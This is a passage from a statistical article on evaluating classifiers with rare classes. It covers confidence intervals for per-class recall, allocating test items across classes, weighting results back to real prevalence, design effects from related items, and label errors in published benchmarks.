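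Measures of the differences between groups are biased in the opposite direction, upward. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups and calculated six common measures, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups because each group was smaller.

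For the variance of per-class scores, there is a simple correction. Chance adds the average squared standard error to it, so evaluators subtract that amount:

estimated true variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ p̂_k(1 − p̂_k)/n_k,

where K is the number of classes. In the 600-item benchmark, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 7.4 points if every true recall were 90%. If the observed standard deviation is 10 points, the estimated true one is √(10² − 7.4²), or 6.7 points.

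An ordinary bootstrap interval overstates how much accuracy varies between groups, because resampling adds a second layer of chance variation to the one already in the scores. In a simulation with 100 groups of equal size and an identical true accuracy of 80%, Lum and colleagues found that no bootstrap interval for the uncorrected variance contained the true value, zero. Subtracting both layers raised the share of intervals containing the true value to 99.7%. When the groups' true accuracies differed, the same correction raised that share from 15.4% to 94.9%.

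For the lowest true recall, evaluators can build an interval from the per-class intervals. Himmelreich and colleagues use the smallest lower limit of any group as a cautious estimate and the smallest upper limit as an optimistic one. They leave out a correction for the number of groups, but only the optimistic estimate needs it:

1. For the lower end, calculate the ordinary 95% Wilson interval for each class and take the smallest lower limit. The class with the lowest true recall has only about a 2.5% chance of a lower limit above its true value, and the smallest lower limit can't be higher than that one.
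2. For the upper end, calculate the Bonferroni intervals and take the smallest upper limit. This step needs the correction because one limit that is too low, in any class, could make the result wrong.

Suppose the lowest score in the benchmark is seven out of ten and every other class scores around 90%. The range for the lowest true recall in any class is then 40% to 93.5%. Evaluators could report, "The lowest observed recall was 70% (7 of 10 threats), and the lowest true recall in any class is between 40% and 94%."

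The smallest lower limit often comes from a class with very little data, while the smallest upper limit tends to come from a class with evidence of poor performance. Himmelreich and colleagues calculated both limits for 18 datasets. The group with the smallest lower limit had 12 or fewer members in six datasets, while the group with the smallest upper limit had at least 27 in all 18. A team can therefore use small lower limits to decide where to collect more items and small upper limits to decide where to improve the classifier.

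Using the lower limit also encourages developers to collect more test data, which usually raises the limit even if the classifier doesn't change. The upper limit usually falls as data are added, so a developer could keep it high by testing as little as possible.

### The standard error of a macro average

The per-class recalls are independent, so their variances add up, and averaging over K classes divides the total by K²:

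variance of macro recall = (1/K²) Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k.

If recall is 90% in all 20 classes of the 600-item benchmark, each class contributes 0.09/n_k to the sum.

| Class count | Number of classes | Share of all items | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 13% | 66% |
| 20 | 6 | 20% | 25% |
| 40 | 4 | 27% | 8% |
| 120 | 2 | 40% | 1% |

The total variance is 0.00027, so the standard error is 1.65 points, compared with 1.2 points for the micro average. This macro average of 600 items is about as precise as an overall accuracy calculated from 329 items. Adding 600 items to the two largest classes would reduce the standard error by less than 0.01 points.

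Evaluators have to use observed recalls in the formula, so a small class with a perfect score adds nothing to the estimated variance. Using observed recalls makes the estimate for a class of ten examples 10% too small on average. Dividing by n_k − 1 instead of n_k removes this bias, but the estimate is still rough. André and colleagues likewise found that intervals for balanced accuracy needed more data than those for overall accuracy.

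The macro average can still reveal differences too small to detect in any single small class. If 14% of the items in every class are discordant, the minimum detectable difference in macro recall is about 6 points. The minimum for a single class of ten items was about 70 points.

### Cells of the confusion matrix

Developers often want to know which classes a classifier confuses. A confusion matrix for 20 classes has 400 cells, 20 for correct answers and 380 for the different kinds of error. With 600 items and a recall of 90%, there are about 60 errors, so at least 320 or so of the error cells will be empty.

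An empty cell is weak evidence that the classifier never makes that error. If it labels none of ten threats as "spam", the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate of that error is 26%. With none in a class of 120, the limit is 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 items without the error, or 175 with a Bonferroni correction for all 380 cells.

Frequent confusions in large classes are easier to measure. If a classifier puts ten of 120 items from one class into the same wrong class, the rate is 8%, with a Wilson interval from 5% to 15%. For smaller classes, evaluators can merge similar categories before counting. If they merge 20 classes into five groups of four, only 20 confusions between groups are possible. Bitterwolf and colleagues extend some of their worst-case measures to such groupings.

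### Claims about categories outside the test

Sometimes evaluators want to know how a system would perform on a category that the benchmark doesn't contain. For example, a moderation team might add a new rule next year and need the same model to handle it. For this question, the sample size is the number of categories, and the number of items in each matters much less.

Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, calculated the minimum number of categories needed to test systems that detect defects in photographs of industrial products. These systems raise an alarm when an image looks unusual, and the goal is to limit false alarms on a type of product that was not in the test. Even if no tested category has any false alarms, at least 14 categories are needed to claim with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is 20% or less. The minimum rises to 29 categories for a rate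 of 10% or less and 59 for 5% or less.

These are the same numbers as for a zero-error test on items, because the calculation is the same. Suppose a share q of all categories always produces false alarms and the rest never do. The average false-alarm rate for a new category is then q, but n randomly chosen categories show no false alarms with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Any 95% upper limit that makes no further assumptions must allow for every q at which this probability exceeds 5%, so it can't be lower than

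1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 14 categories, this is 19.3%. More photographs of the same 14 products would not lower it, because they would give no information about the products the sample missed.

Meeting the three minimums is necessary but may not be sufficient. Thai and Nguyen's method, which also allows for several simultaneous claims, requires at least 60, 240 and 958 categories. They had only three or four for the final check in each experiment, and none of their 960 configurations produced a usable alarm threshold. When they counted images instead of categories, they had 72 to 191 units and found a threshold in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset. But those thresholds applied only to the mixture of products already in the data.

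The two kinds of uncertainty can be combined in one formula. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true recalls across all possible categories. If the K tested categories are a random sample, the variance of their macro average as an estimate for the whole population of categories is approximately

τ²/K + (1/K²) Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k.

More items per class reduce only the second term. If true recalls average 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error for the 600-item benchmark is about 2.7 points. With unlimited items in the same 20 classes, it would still be 2.2 points. The recall for any one new category would typically differ from the average by about 10 points.

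The 20 categories exceed the minimum of 14 but not that of 29. Even if the classifier made no errors in any of them, the benchmark could not show that the average error rate on new categories is below 13.9%. That limit also assumes a random choice of categories. Moderation teams usually choose theirs according to policy, and a new rule may cover content that earlier rules left out because it was hard to define.

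## Dividing test examples among common and rare classes

In the 600-item benchmark, most of the uncertainty in the macro average comes from the eight smallest classes and almost none from the two largest. Using fewer items from the largest classes and more from the smallest would reduce that uncertainty without any extra labelling. It would also change the mix of classes in the test set, which affects precision and overall accuracy.

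### Three ways to divide 600 items

Proportional allocation matches each class's share of the test items to its prevalence, as in a random sample of a platform's posts. The two largest classes would then make up 20% of the items each, and the eight smallest 1.7% each. Equal allocation would give every class 30 items. A third method guarantees every class a minimum and divides the remaining items in proportion to prevalence. With a minimum of 20, the 14 smallest classes get 20 items each and the six largest share the other 320.

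The table gives the items per class, with the standard error of a 90% recall in brackets. The last two rows assume 90% recall in every class.

| | In proportion | Equal | Minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 largest classes | 120 (2.7 points) | 30 (5.5) | 96 (3.1) |
| Each of the next 4 | 40 (4.7) | 30 (5.5) | 32 (5.3) |
| Each of the next 6 | 20 (6.7) | 30 (5.5) | 20 (6.7) |
| Each of the 8 smallest | 10 (9.5) | 30 (5.5) | 20 (6.7) |
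| Standard error of the macro average | 1.65 points | 1.22 points | 1.38 points |
| Standard error of the micro average, weighted to prevalence | 1.22 points | 1.79 points | 1.28 points |

Equal allocation is best for the macro average and worst for the micro average. The minimum of 20 test examples per class gives almost two-thirds of the possible improvement in the macro average and adds only 0.06 points to the standard error of the micro average.

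The choice of allocation also affects which claims the benchmark can support. A perfect score on 30 items shows that recall exceeds 90%, so equal allocation makes that claim possible for all 20 classes instead of six. But with equal allocation, no class is large enough to reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 90%, which proportional allocation allows in the two largest classes.

A sensible procedure is to choose the claim that every class must support, then set the minimum to the number of examples per class that the claim requires. With 20 classes, a minimum of 29 uses 580 of the 600 examples. A minimum of 62, enough to put the lower Wilson limit within 10 points of a 90% score, would require 1,240, so the designers would need a larger test set or a weaker claim.

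### Neyman's optimal allocation

If some classes are harder than others, neither equal nor proportional allocation is exactly optimal. The statistician Jerzy Neyman derived the best division for a weighted average of class scores. Let c_k be the weight of class k in the average, which is 1/K for the macro average of K classes and the class's prevalence for the micro average. The variance of the average is the sum of c_k²p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k over all classes. One more item in class k lowers it by about c_k²p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k². In the best allocation this reduction is the same for every class, since otherwise moving an item from one class to another would help. Therefore

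n_k is proportional to c_k√(p_k(1 − p_k)).

The rule assigns more test examples to classes with recall near 50% than to classes with recall near 100%. If all classes have the same recall, it divides the examples equally among classes for the macro average and in proportion to class frequency for the micro average.

The formula depends on the recalls that the test is meant to measure, so designers have to guess them. Suppose they expect 70% recall in the eight rarest classes and 95% in the other twelve. For the macro average, the rule gives each rare class about 44 items and each of the others about 21. If the guess is right, the standard error is 1.28 points, compared with 1.37 for equal allocation. If the recalls are actually the other way around, the standard error is 1.80 points, compared with 1.55 for equal allocation. The wrong guess therefore adds 0.25 points, while the right one saves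 only 0.09. A benchmark also has to serve many classifiers, which may have low recall in different classes, so equal allocation is usually the safer choice for a macro average.

Evaluators can avoid the guess by sampling in stages. *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?* (2026), a study of cocoa maps in Côte d'Ivoire, divided the country into landscape strata and labelled random points in each. Labelling in a stratum stopped when the Wilson interval was within 5 percentage points on either side or when the stratum had 384 sample points, the number that the simple formula requires at 50% accuracy. The strata ended with 189 to 374 sample points. A lucky run of correct answers can end such sampling too early, so it helps to set a minimum number of sample points.

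### How oversampling changes precision

Oversampling a rare class means giving it a larger share of the test set than it has in use. Its recall stays the same, but its precision rises. If r is the recall of a class, f is its false-positive rate (the share of other items that the classifier wrongly puts in it) and π is its prevalence, then

precision = rπ/(rπ + f(1 − π)).

A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% for a class has a precision of 83% when the class's prevalence is 5%, but only 31% when it is 0.5%. In a benchmark with 20 classes of equal size, every class has a prevalence of 5%. A moderation team could therefore see a precision of 83% for threats in the benchmark, but if only 0.5% of the posts on its platform are threats, more than two-thirds of the posts flagged as threats there would be false alarms.

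The false-positive rate can change too, because it is an average over all the other classes. Suppose the classifier mistakes 5% of harassing posts for threats, but only 0.1% of all other posts. If harassment makes up 10% of the non-threats in the test set, the false-positive rate is 0.59%. If it makes up 1% of the non-threats on the platform, the rate there is 0.15%. A precision estimate that combines the platform's prevalence of threats with the test set's false-positive rate would then be too low.

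### Weighting back to prevalence

Evaluators can correct for the artificial mix by giving each item a weight, the prevalence of its true class divided by that class's share of the test set:

w_k = π_k/(n_k/n).

They then calculate precision, F1 or overall accuracy from weighted counts.

Suppose threats make up 30 of 600 test items but only 0.5% of posts on the platform. The classifier finds 27 of them and raises six false alarms on the other 570 items, so the unweighted precision is 27/33, or 82%. Each threat gets a weight of 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. If the other classes have the same proportions relative to each other as on the platform, each of their items gets a weight of 0.995/0.95 ≈ 1.05. The 27 correct detections now count as 2.7 and the six false alarms as 6.3, which gives a precision of 30%.

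This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on six false alarms. The Wilson interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.5% to 2.3%. Even if the recall were exactly 90%, precision on the platform could range from 17% to 48%. Evaluators need more items from outside the class to narrow this range.

Weighting also requires knowing the prevalence of each class, which normally takes a labelled random sample of real posts, and it assumes that the test posts in each class resemble those on the platform.

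Unequal weights reduce the precision of an average, because a few heavily weighted items dominate it. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same standard error:

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw², summing over all items.

With equal allocation in the 600-item benchmark, each item from the two largest classes has a weight of 4, and each item from the eight smallest has a weight of ⅓. The effective sample size for the micro average is then only 281, compared with 545 under the minimum of 20 items per class.

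### Advice from land-cover mapping

Mapmakers have long faced this choice because the changes they map, such as deforestation, often cover a small part of the area. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, recommend sampling 50 to 100 points in each rare class and dividing the rest in proportion to area. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, also recommends sampling randomly within each class and setting a minimum sample size per class.

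Olofsson and colleagues illustrate their advice with an invented map on which deforestation covers 2% of the area, new forest 1.5%, unchanged forest 32% and unchanged open land 64.5%. They compare five ways to divide about 640 sample points. The area in the last column is the true extent of deforestation, estimated from the sample and including places the map missed.

| Points in deforestation | Standard error, precision for deforestation | Standard error, overall accuracy | Standard error, area of deforestation |
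|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (equal allocation) | 3.6 points | 1.3 points | 4,035 hectares |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 3,307 |
| 75 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 3,138 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 3,125 |
| 13 (proportional allocation) | 13.2 | 1.0 | 3,600 |

They chose 75, which reduces the standard error of the precision for deforestation by more than half compared with proportional allocation and barely affects overall accuracy. It is also close to the best choice for estimating area, for which both extremes do worse.

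The sample is divided by the class that the map assigned, so the design sets the number of points used to estimate precision, but the number used to estimate recall depends on chance. In the example, 66 of the 75 points mapped as deforestation were correct, a precision of 88% with a margin of 7 percentage points. Of the 490 points in the two unchanged classes, three were actually deforestation. Without weighting, the map found 66 of 69 deforested points, a recall of 96%. But each of the 75 points represents about 2,700 pixels of the map, and each of the three missed points represents more than 19,000. Weighting the points accordingly lowers the recall to 75%, with a margin of 21 percentage points.

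### Sampling for precision and recall together

Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, calculated how to measure precision and recall with as few labels as possible. They worked on Yahoo Mail, where classifiers sort emails into categories such as finance and travel, some of which cover less than 1% of mail. They wanted a margin of error of at most 5 points for each measure.

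In the main example, annotators label 5,000 random emails. The classifier flags 160 of them as belonging to the category, 138 correctly, and misses another 108 that belong to it. Precision is 86.3%, with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points, and recall is 56.1%, with a margin of 6.2 points. Both margins are too wide.

Shang and colleagues instead draw one random sample from the emails that the classifier flags and another from those it doesn't. Precision comes from the first sample alone, so labelling more flagged emails always narrows its interval. Recall also depends on the missed emails, which are in the second sample, so there is an optimal ratio. Let Ω₁ be the odds that a flagged email belongs to the category and Ω₀ the odds that an unflagged one does. The interval for recall is narrowest when

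flagged emails labelled/unflagged emails labelled = √(Ω₀/Ω₁).

In the example, these odds are about 6.3 and 0.023, so the best ratio is about one flagged email to 17 unflagged ones. This is 1.8 times the natural share. The next table shows the results of the paper's formulas for several ways of dividing 5,000 labels.

| Flagged emails | Unflagged emails | Margin for precision | Margin for recall |
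|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (natural share) | 4,840 | 5.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 284 (best for recall) | 4,716 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 709 (5 times oversampled) | 4,291 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,242 (10 times oversampled) | 3,758 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

Oversampling greatly narrows the margin for precision but barely changes the margin for recall. Still, even the first row has a narrower margin for recall than the 6.2 points from the ordinary random sample, because the classifier runs on all incoming mail and the team knows the exact share it flags rather than estimating it from the sample. Evaluators can get this benefit without oversampling.

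For a classifier with almost the same scores, Shang and colleagues calculate that 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails are enough for both margins. An ordinary random sample would need about 7,700 emails. These numbers are large mainly because the classifier flags few emails. Another classifier, which flags 31% of emails, needs only 447 labels in total.

In 12 simulated settings with 5,000 or 10,000 items, the intervals had coverage between 92.7% and 96.1%. The formulas rely on a normal approximation, so they don't suit a class with only ten items.

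Both this method and the mapmakers' method base the sample on one classifier's output. Olofsson and colleagues point out that such a sample remains valid for assessing other maps if evaluators keep the original weights, though the standard errors may be larger.

### The cost of finding rare examples

These calculations assume that enough examples exist to choose from. If a class makes up 0.5% of posts, a team needs to screen about 10,000 random posts on average to find 50 examples, or about 12,400 to be 95% sure of finding 50. Screening 10,000 posts at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours.

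Random screening requires a lot of labeling, but its results are the easiest to interpret because the examples it finds are a fair sample of the class. The same posts also supply examples of every other class. The 9,950 or so posts outside the class can be used to estimate prevalence and the false-positive rate. With that many posts, a false-positive rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

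A keyword search or an existing classifier can find candidates much faster, but it finds only the examples it can recognize. A search for "kill" will miss a threat that mentions only the victim's address and a date. If the tested classifier relies on similar clues, its recall will look too high. A team that collects its examples with the classifier under test will measure a recall of 100%, because anything the classifier misses never enters the test set.

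In *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, Sasli and Coughlin (2026) show how large the difference between easy and hard examples can be. They removed one class at a time from a classifier's training data and used an anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual inputs, to look for members of that class. They then trained the classifier on a few random examples of the class and compared its recall on members the detector had flagged with its recall on members the detector had missed.

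One of the study's datasets, Gravity Spy, contains 22 types of noise from gravitational-wave detectors. After one training example, the classifier recognized 69% of flagged members and 24% of the others, and the gap closed only after about 40 examples. In CIFAR-100, recall for flagged members was 86% after one example, while recall for the others was only 79% after 40. A test set of only flagged members would have overstated recall in both datasets, although the study is about choosing training data and a keyword search may behave differently.

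If a search finds 80% of a class and the classifier gets 95% of those examples right, its recall on the whole class could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how it handles the other 20%. More examples from the same search would not narrow this range. Labeling a random sample of the posts that the search did not select and weighting the two groups, as in the Yahoo Mail design, would narrow it. But if the class makes up 0.5% of posts and the search misses a fifth of it, only about one in 1,000 of the remaining posts belongs to the class. Finding ten missed examples would take about 10,000 labels, enough to find about 50 examples of the class by sampling randomly from all posts.

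Generating synthetic test items avoids the search for examples of rare classes. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) built a content moderation test set with 52 narrow categories. A language model rewrote each harmless text twice, once to violate the target category and once to violate a closely related one. A second language model checked the results and discarded items whose labels looked wrong. The method is meant to give classes of similar size at little cost, but one of the broader groupings ended up with a single test item, and the paper omits that grouping's scores as unreliable.

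Recall on synthetic items measures how well a classifier handles posts written by a language model, which may differ from what users write. It is hard to predict whether this estimate will be too high or too low. Generated violations may be unusually explicit, and the check may remove ambiguous items, both of which make the test easier, but pairing each category with a closely related one makes the test harder than ordinary traffic. Synthetic items are useful for finding weaknesses. A team that wants to estimate recall on its platform also needs real items, and should report the two results separately.

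### Two long-tailed benchmarks

A dataset is long-tailed if a few classes are common and many are rare. LVIS, a collection of photographs for testing whether programs can find and outline objects, was designed with this problem in mind. For *LVIS* (2019), Gupta, Dollár and Girshick labelled 5,000 validation images and found objects from 977 categories, with a median of nine objects per category. Labelling more images adds examples but also turns up new rare categories, so the dataset stays long-tailed. After a quality check, the first release had 1,230 categories, of which only 830 appeared in the validation images. A later version has 1,203 categories and 19,800 validation images, according to *MosaicFusion* (2023).

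To save labelling, the LVIS team checked only some of the images for each category. Annotators marked every example of the category in one set of images and confirmed that a second set contained none. The team limited the first set to 1% of all images, so that common categories would not use up the budget, and aimed for 1% in the second. They also avoided using classifiers to choose images.

A program's score in a category, measured as average precision, depends on the size of these sets. Average precision combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds. In a trial on an older dataset with 80 categories, the score fell by about 2 points when the number of images without the category rose from 50 to 5,000.

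The LVIS test server reports only the average over all categories, partly because scores for rare categories would be unstable. In the same trial, the average stayed fairly steady even with five positive images per category, with the middle half of the repeated results within 2 points of each other. This supports including small classes in an average, but it does not support reporting their scores individually.

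*GoEmotions* (2020) is a dataset of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. According to *Expansion Quantization Network* (2024), it has 43,410 comments for training, 5,426 for validation and 5,427 for testing. A model page on Hugging Face lists 504 test examples for admiration, 37 for embarrassment, 23 for nervousness, 16 for pride, 11 for relief and 6 for grief. That model's recall is zero for grief, pride and relief.

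When a class has six test examples, even a large change in recall can be weak evidence of a real improvement. *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a recall of 50% for grief, compared with zero in the original GoEmotions paper, and suggests that longer training is the probable reason. Grief has six test comments, so the newer model identified three correctly and the original identified none. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

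Moving comments from the training set to the test set would not help much. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports only 39 training comments labelled with grief alone, so moving them would leave almost none for training. At the rate found in the test set, collecting 50 grief comments for testing would require labelling about 45,000 random comments, more than the training set contains.

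## Related items and wrong labels

A team that can't find enough examples of a rare class may use ten threats from the same user, cut a long document into several items, or have a language model write five variations on one prompt. This gives the class more items, but related items carry less information than independent ones, because a classifier that gets one of them right will probably get the others right too. Wrong labels instead bias the score, and a larger test set doesn't remove that bias.

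### The design effect

Related items share a source, such as an author, a document or a template. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between a classifier's results on two items from the same source. It is 0 if sharing a source makes no difference, and 1 if the classifier gets either all of a source's items right or all of them wrong.

If each item scores 1 or 0, its variance is p(1 − p), and two items from one source have a covariance of ρp(1 − p). When n items come in groups of m, each item shares its source with m − 1 others. The variance of the number of correct answers is then

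np(1 − p) + n(m − 1)ρp(1 − p),

and dividing by n² gives the variance of the score:

[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

When items in a class are related, the variance of the class's score is the variance for independent items multiplied by the design effect. For items written from templates, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between items from the same template. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 40 items from 10 templates with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 40 items give about as much precision as 21 independent ones. At a score of 90%, the Wilson interval widens from 77–96% to 71–97%.

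Writing more variants of the same templates soon stops helping, because the effective sample size with R sources cannot exceed R/ρ. For ten templates with ρ = 0.3, that limit is 33. The next table shows the effective sample sizes of the classes in the 600-item benchmark at the same ρ.

| Class count | 2 items per source | 5 items per source | 10 items per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
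| 20 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| 40 | 31 | 18 | 11 |
| 120 | 92 | 55 | 32 |

With five posts per author, even the two largest classes have fewer than the 62 items needed to put the lower Wilson limit within 10 points of a 90% score.

Anglin suggests using the average size for m when sources differ in size. This works when the sizes are similar, but not when one source contributes most of the items. Suppose one user wrote 31 of 40 threats and nine others wrote one each. The average is four, as before, but the exact design effect, 1 + ρ(Σm²/n − 1), is 8.0, so the 40 threats are equivalent to only five independent ones.

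### Maths templates and software repositories

ρ varies greatly between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured its effects on two of them. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, turns grade-school maths questions into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu had a small language model attempt each problem repeatedly, then drew thousands of 100-problem tests with the same mix of difficulty but different numbers of templates.

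| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide, while the spread of the scores more than tripled. Coverage in the first row exceeds 95% because those tests use a large share of the available templates, so the scores vary less than the formula assumes. Templates explained about three-quarters of the variance in success between problems. At that level, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

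On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the median ρ across 129 published sets of results was only 0.034. The standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 random tasks and 9.0 with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, coverage of the ordinary interval fell from 95% to 83%. This loss was much smaller than on GSM-Symbolic, but it shows that even a low ρ matters when many items share a source.

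### Repairing the interval with a pilot

Evaluators who know ρ can multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. They can estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark or from a pilot, which is a separate test with several items from each of multiple sources. In the test with ten templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points and Qiu's pilot gave a factor of 2.8. The product is 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. The widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage on GSM-Symbolic and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench Verified.

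Qiu recommends using at least 15 sources in the pilot. With six sources, the predicted spread ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. A class of ten items is too small for such a pilot, so its evaluators would have to use the ρ from larger classes and assume that it applies.

The repair failed for pass@16, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Estimates of ρ for that measure ranged from 0 to 0.61, and coverage with ten templates was only 76%. Qiu also does not show that one model's ρ can be used for another. On SWE-bench Verified, most systems had ρ values between 0.007 and 0.073.

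ρ can also be high for reasons other than shared sources. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, another maths benchmark, by subject and difficulty. The scores varied only because each test had a different mix of groups. The correction appeared to work well, but fixing the mix raised the ordinary interval's coverage to 99% without it. In a benchmark with 20 classes, evaluators should therefore compute ρ within classes. Otherwise, if one forum were full of easy spam and another full of hard threats, the difference in their scores would look like a source effect.

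### Classes with only a few sources

Without a pilot, evaluators have to estimate the effect of sources from the test itself. Miller recommends using clustered standard errors for this. For each source, evaluators add up the differences between its items' scores and the average score, then square the total. They sum these squares across sources, take the square root and divide by n. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 maths questions in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

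These benchmarks have hundreds of sources, but a rare class may have only three, so the formula estimates the variation between sources from those three. With two sources of equal size, it gives on average half the true variance. With one, the items' differences from the mean add up to zero, so the standard error is zero however many items the source supplied. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole sources, has the same weakness. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench Verified, its coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

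Bowyer and colleagues simulated this problem with the same test sizes as in their experiment on independent items, from 3 to 100. They gave each source its own true accuracy, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall one. In small tests, ordinary and clustered intervals both contained the overall accuracy less often than they should, and the Wilson interval, which ignores sources, also failed. Only a Bayesian interval that models the sources had the right coverage at every size. To compute it, evaluators

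1. draw 10,000 pairs of values at random, one for the overall accuracy and one for how similar the sources are;
2. weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of correct answers in each source;
3. redraw from the pairs in proportion to their weights, and take the middle 95% of the accuracies.

The interval also did well when Bowyer and colleagues fixed the overall accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. But they still drew the similarity of the sources from the interval's own prior, which again favours it.

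Anglin tested simpler corrections on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people. The true score was 90%, and ρ was about 0.11. With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval contained the true score only about 65% of the time. The cluster bootstrap interval always contained it less than 95% of the time, and less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people.

Anglin brought coverage close to 95% by combining two adjustments, dividing n by the design effect and then multiplying the result by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of sources. The second adjustment allows for the difficulty of estimating variation from few sources, as t is 2.26 for ten sources and 4.30 for three. The 40 items from ten templates then count as 16 instead of 21, and the Wilson interval for a 90% score runs from 67% to 98%. If the classifier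 gets every item in the class right, the test provides no estimate of ρ, so evaluators need a value from elsewhere.

It is better to avoid the problem when collecting items, by taking fewer texts from each person. With 400 texts and a ρ of 0.1, Anglin calculates a margin of error of 4.3 points for ten texts per person and 9.3 points for 50.

Related items also affect comparisons of two classifiers, because McNemar's test assumes that discordant items are independent. A cautious alternative is to count each source once, for the classifier that does better on it. The smallest significant result in the exact test is then six sources to none, so a class whose items come from four forums could never show a significant difference.

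### Repeated runs of a model

Several runs of a model on one item also form a group of related results. Extra runs reduce only the variation between runs, as in Miller's formula for comparing two models. In one of Miller's examples, the items' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6. Two runs per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Ten items with many runs each would therefore be, at best, as precise as 30 items with one run each.

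Evaluators who run each item several times should average the runs of each item and calculate the standard error from those averages. A common mistake is to repeat the whole test several times and report only how much the total score varies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of items.

Repeated runs are most useful for comparing two language models on the same items, where much of the variation between items cancels out. Wang found that most of the remaining noise usually came from variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of a typical pair of models had to differ by about 8 points to be significantly different with one run per problem, but by only 2 to 4 points when Wang averaged many runs.

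Making a model less random does not necessarily reduce the total variance. In another of Miller's examples, a model that always gives its most likely answer has no run-to-run variance, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single random run.

### How wrong labels bias a score

In a class of 20 items, one wrong label caps a perfect classifier at 95%, because the classifier puts that item in its true class and loses a point for it. In a class of ten, the cap is 90%. More generally, suppose a share e of the items labelled as a class don't belong there. If the classifier has recall r on the real members and puts a share q of the others in the class too, its expected score is

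(1 − e)r + eq.

Adding items labelled in the same way does not change this value. With e = 5%, r = 95% and q = 0, the expected score is about 90%. With 2,000 items, the interval would be roughly 89% to 92%, so the larger test would only make evaluators more confident in a wrong number. Wrong labels affect zero-error tests even more. If 2% of labels are wrong, a perfect classifier has only a 30% chance of matching the labels on 59 items in a row.

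The bias can also go the other way. A classifier trained on data with the same labelling mistakes may repeat them, which makes q large and hides its errors.

Rare classes are especially vulnerable to wrong labels because items from all the other classes can be mislabeled as belonging to them. Suppose threats make up 0.5% of posts, and annotators recognize 90% of them but also label 0.1% of other posts as threats. In 10,000 posts, they would correctly label 45 threats and mislabel about ten other posts, so about 18% of the posts labeled as threats would be wrong.

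### Label errors in published benchmarks

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. An algorithm flagged suspicious items, and five crowd workers checked each item sent to them. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, 1,428 had a clear correct label. In the rest, the image showed objects from both suggested classes or from neither, or the workers did not reach a majority.

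Later audits also found many errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues inspected every item that at least one of several language models got wrong. In most of the 15 benchmarks they revised, faulty items caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. In a benchmark of medical calculations, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 27% of 1,047 labels as likely errors. Physicians agreed in all seven cases they reviewed, but that is too few to confirm the 27% figure.

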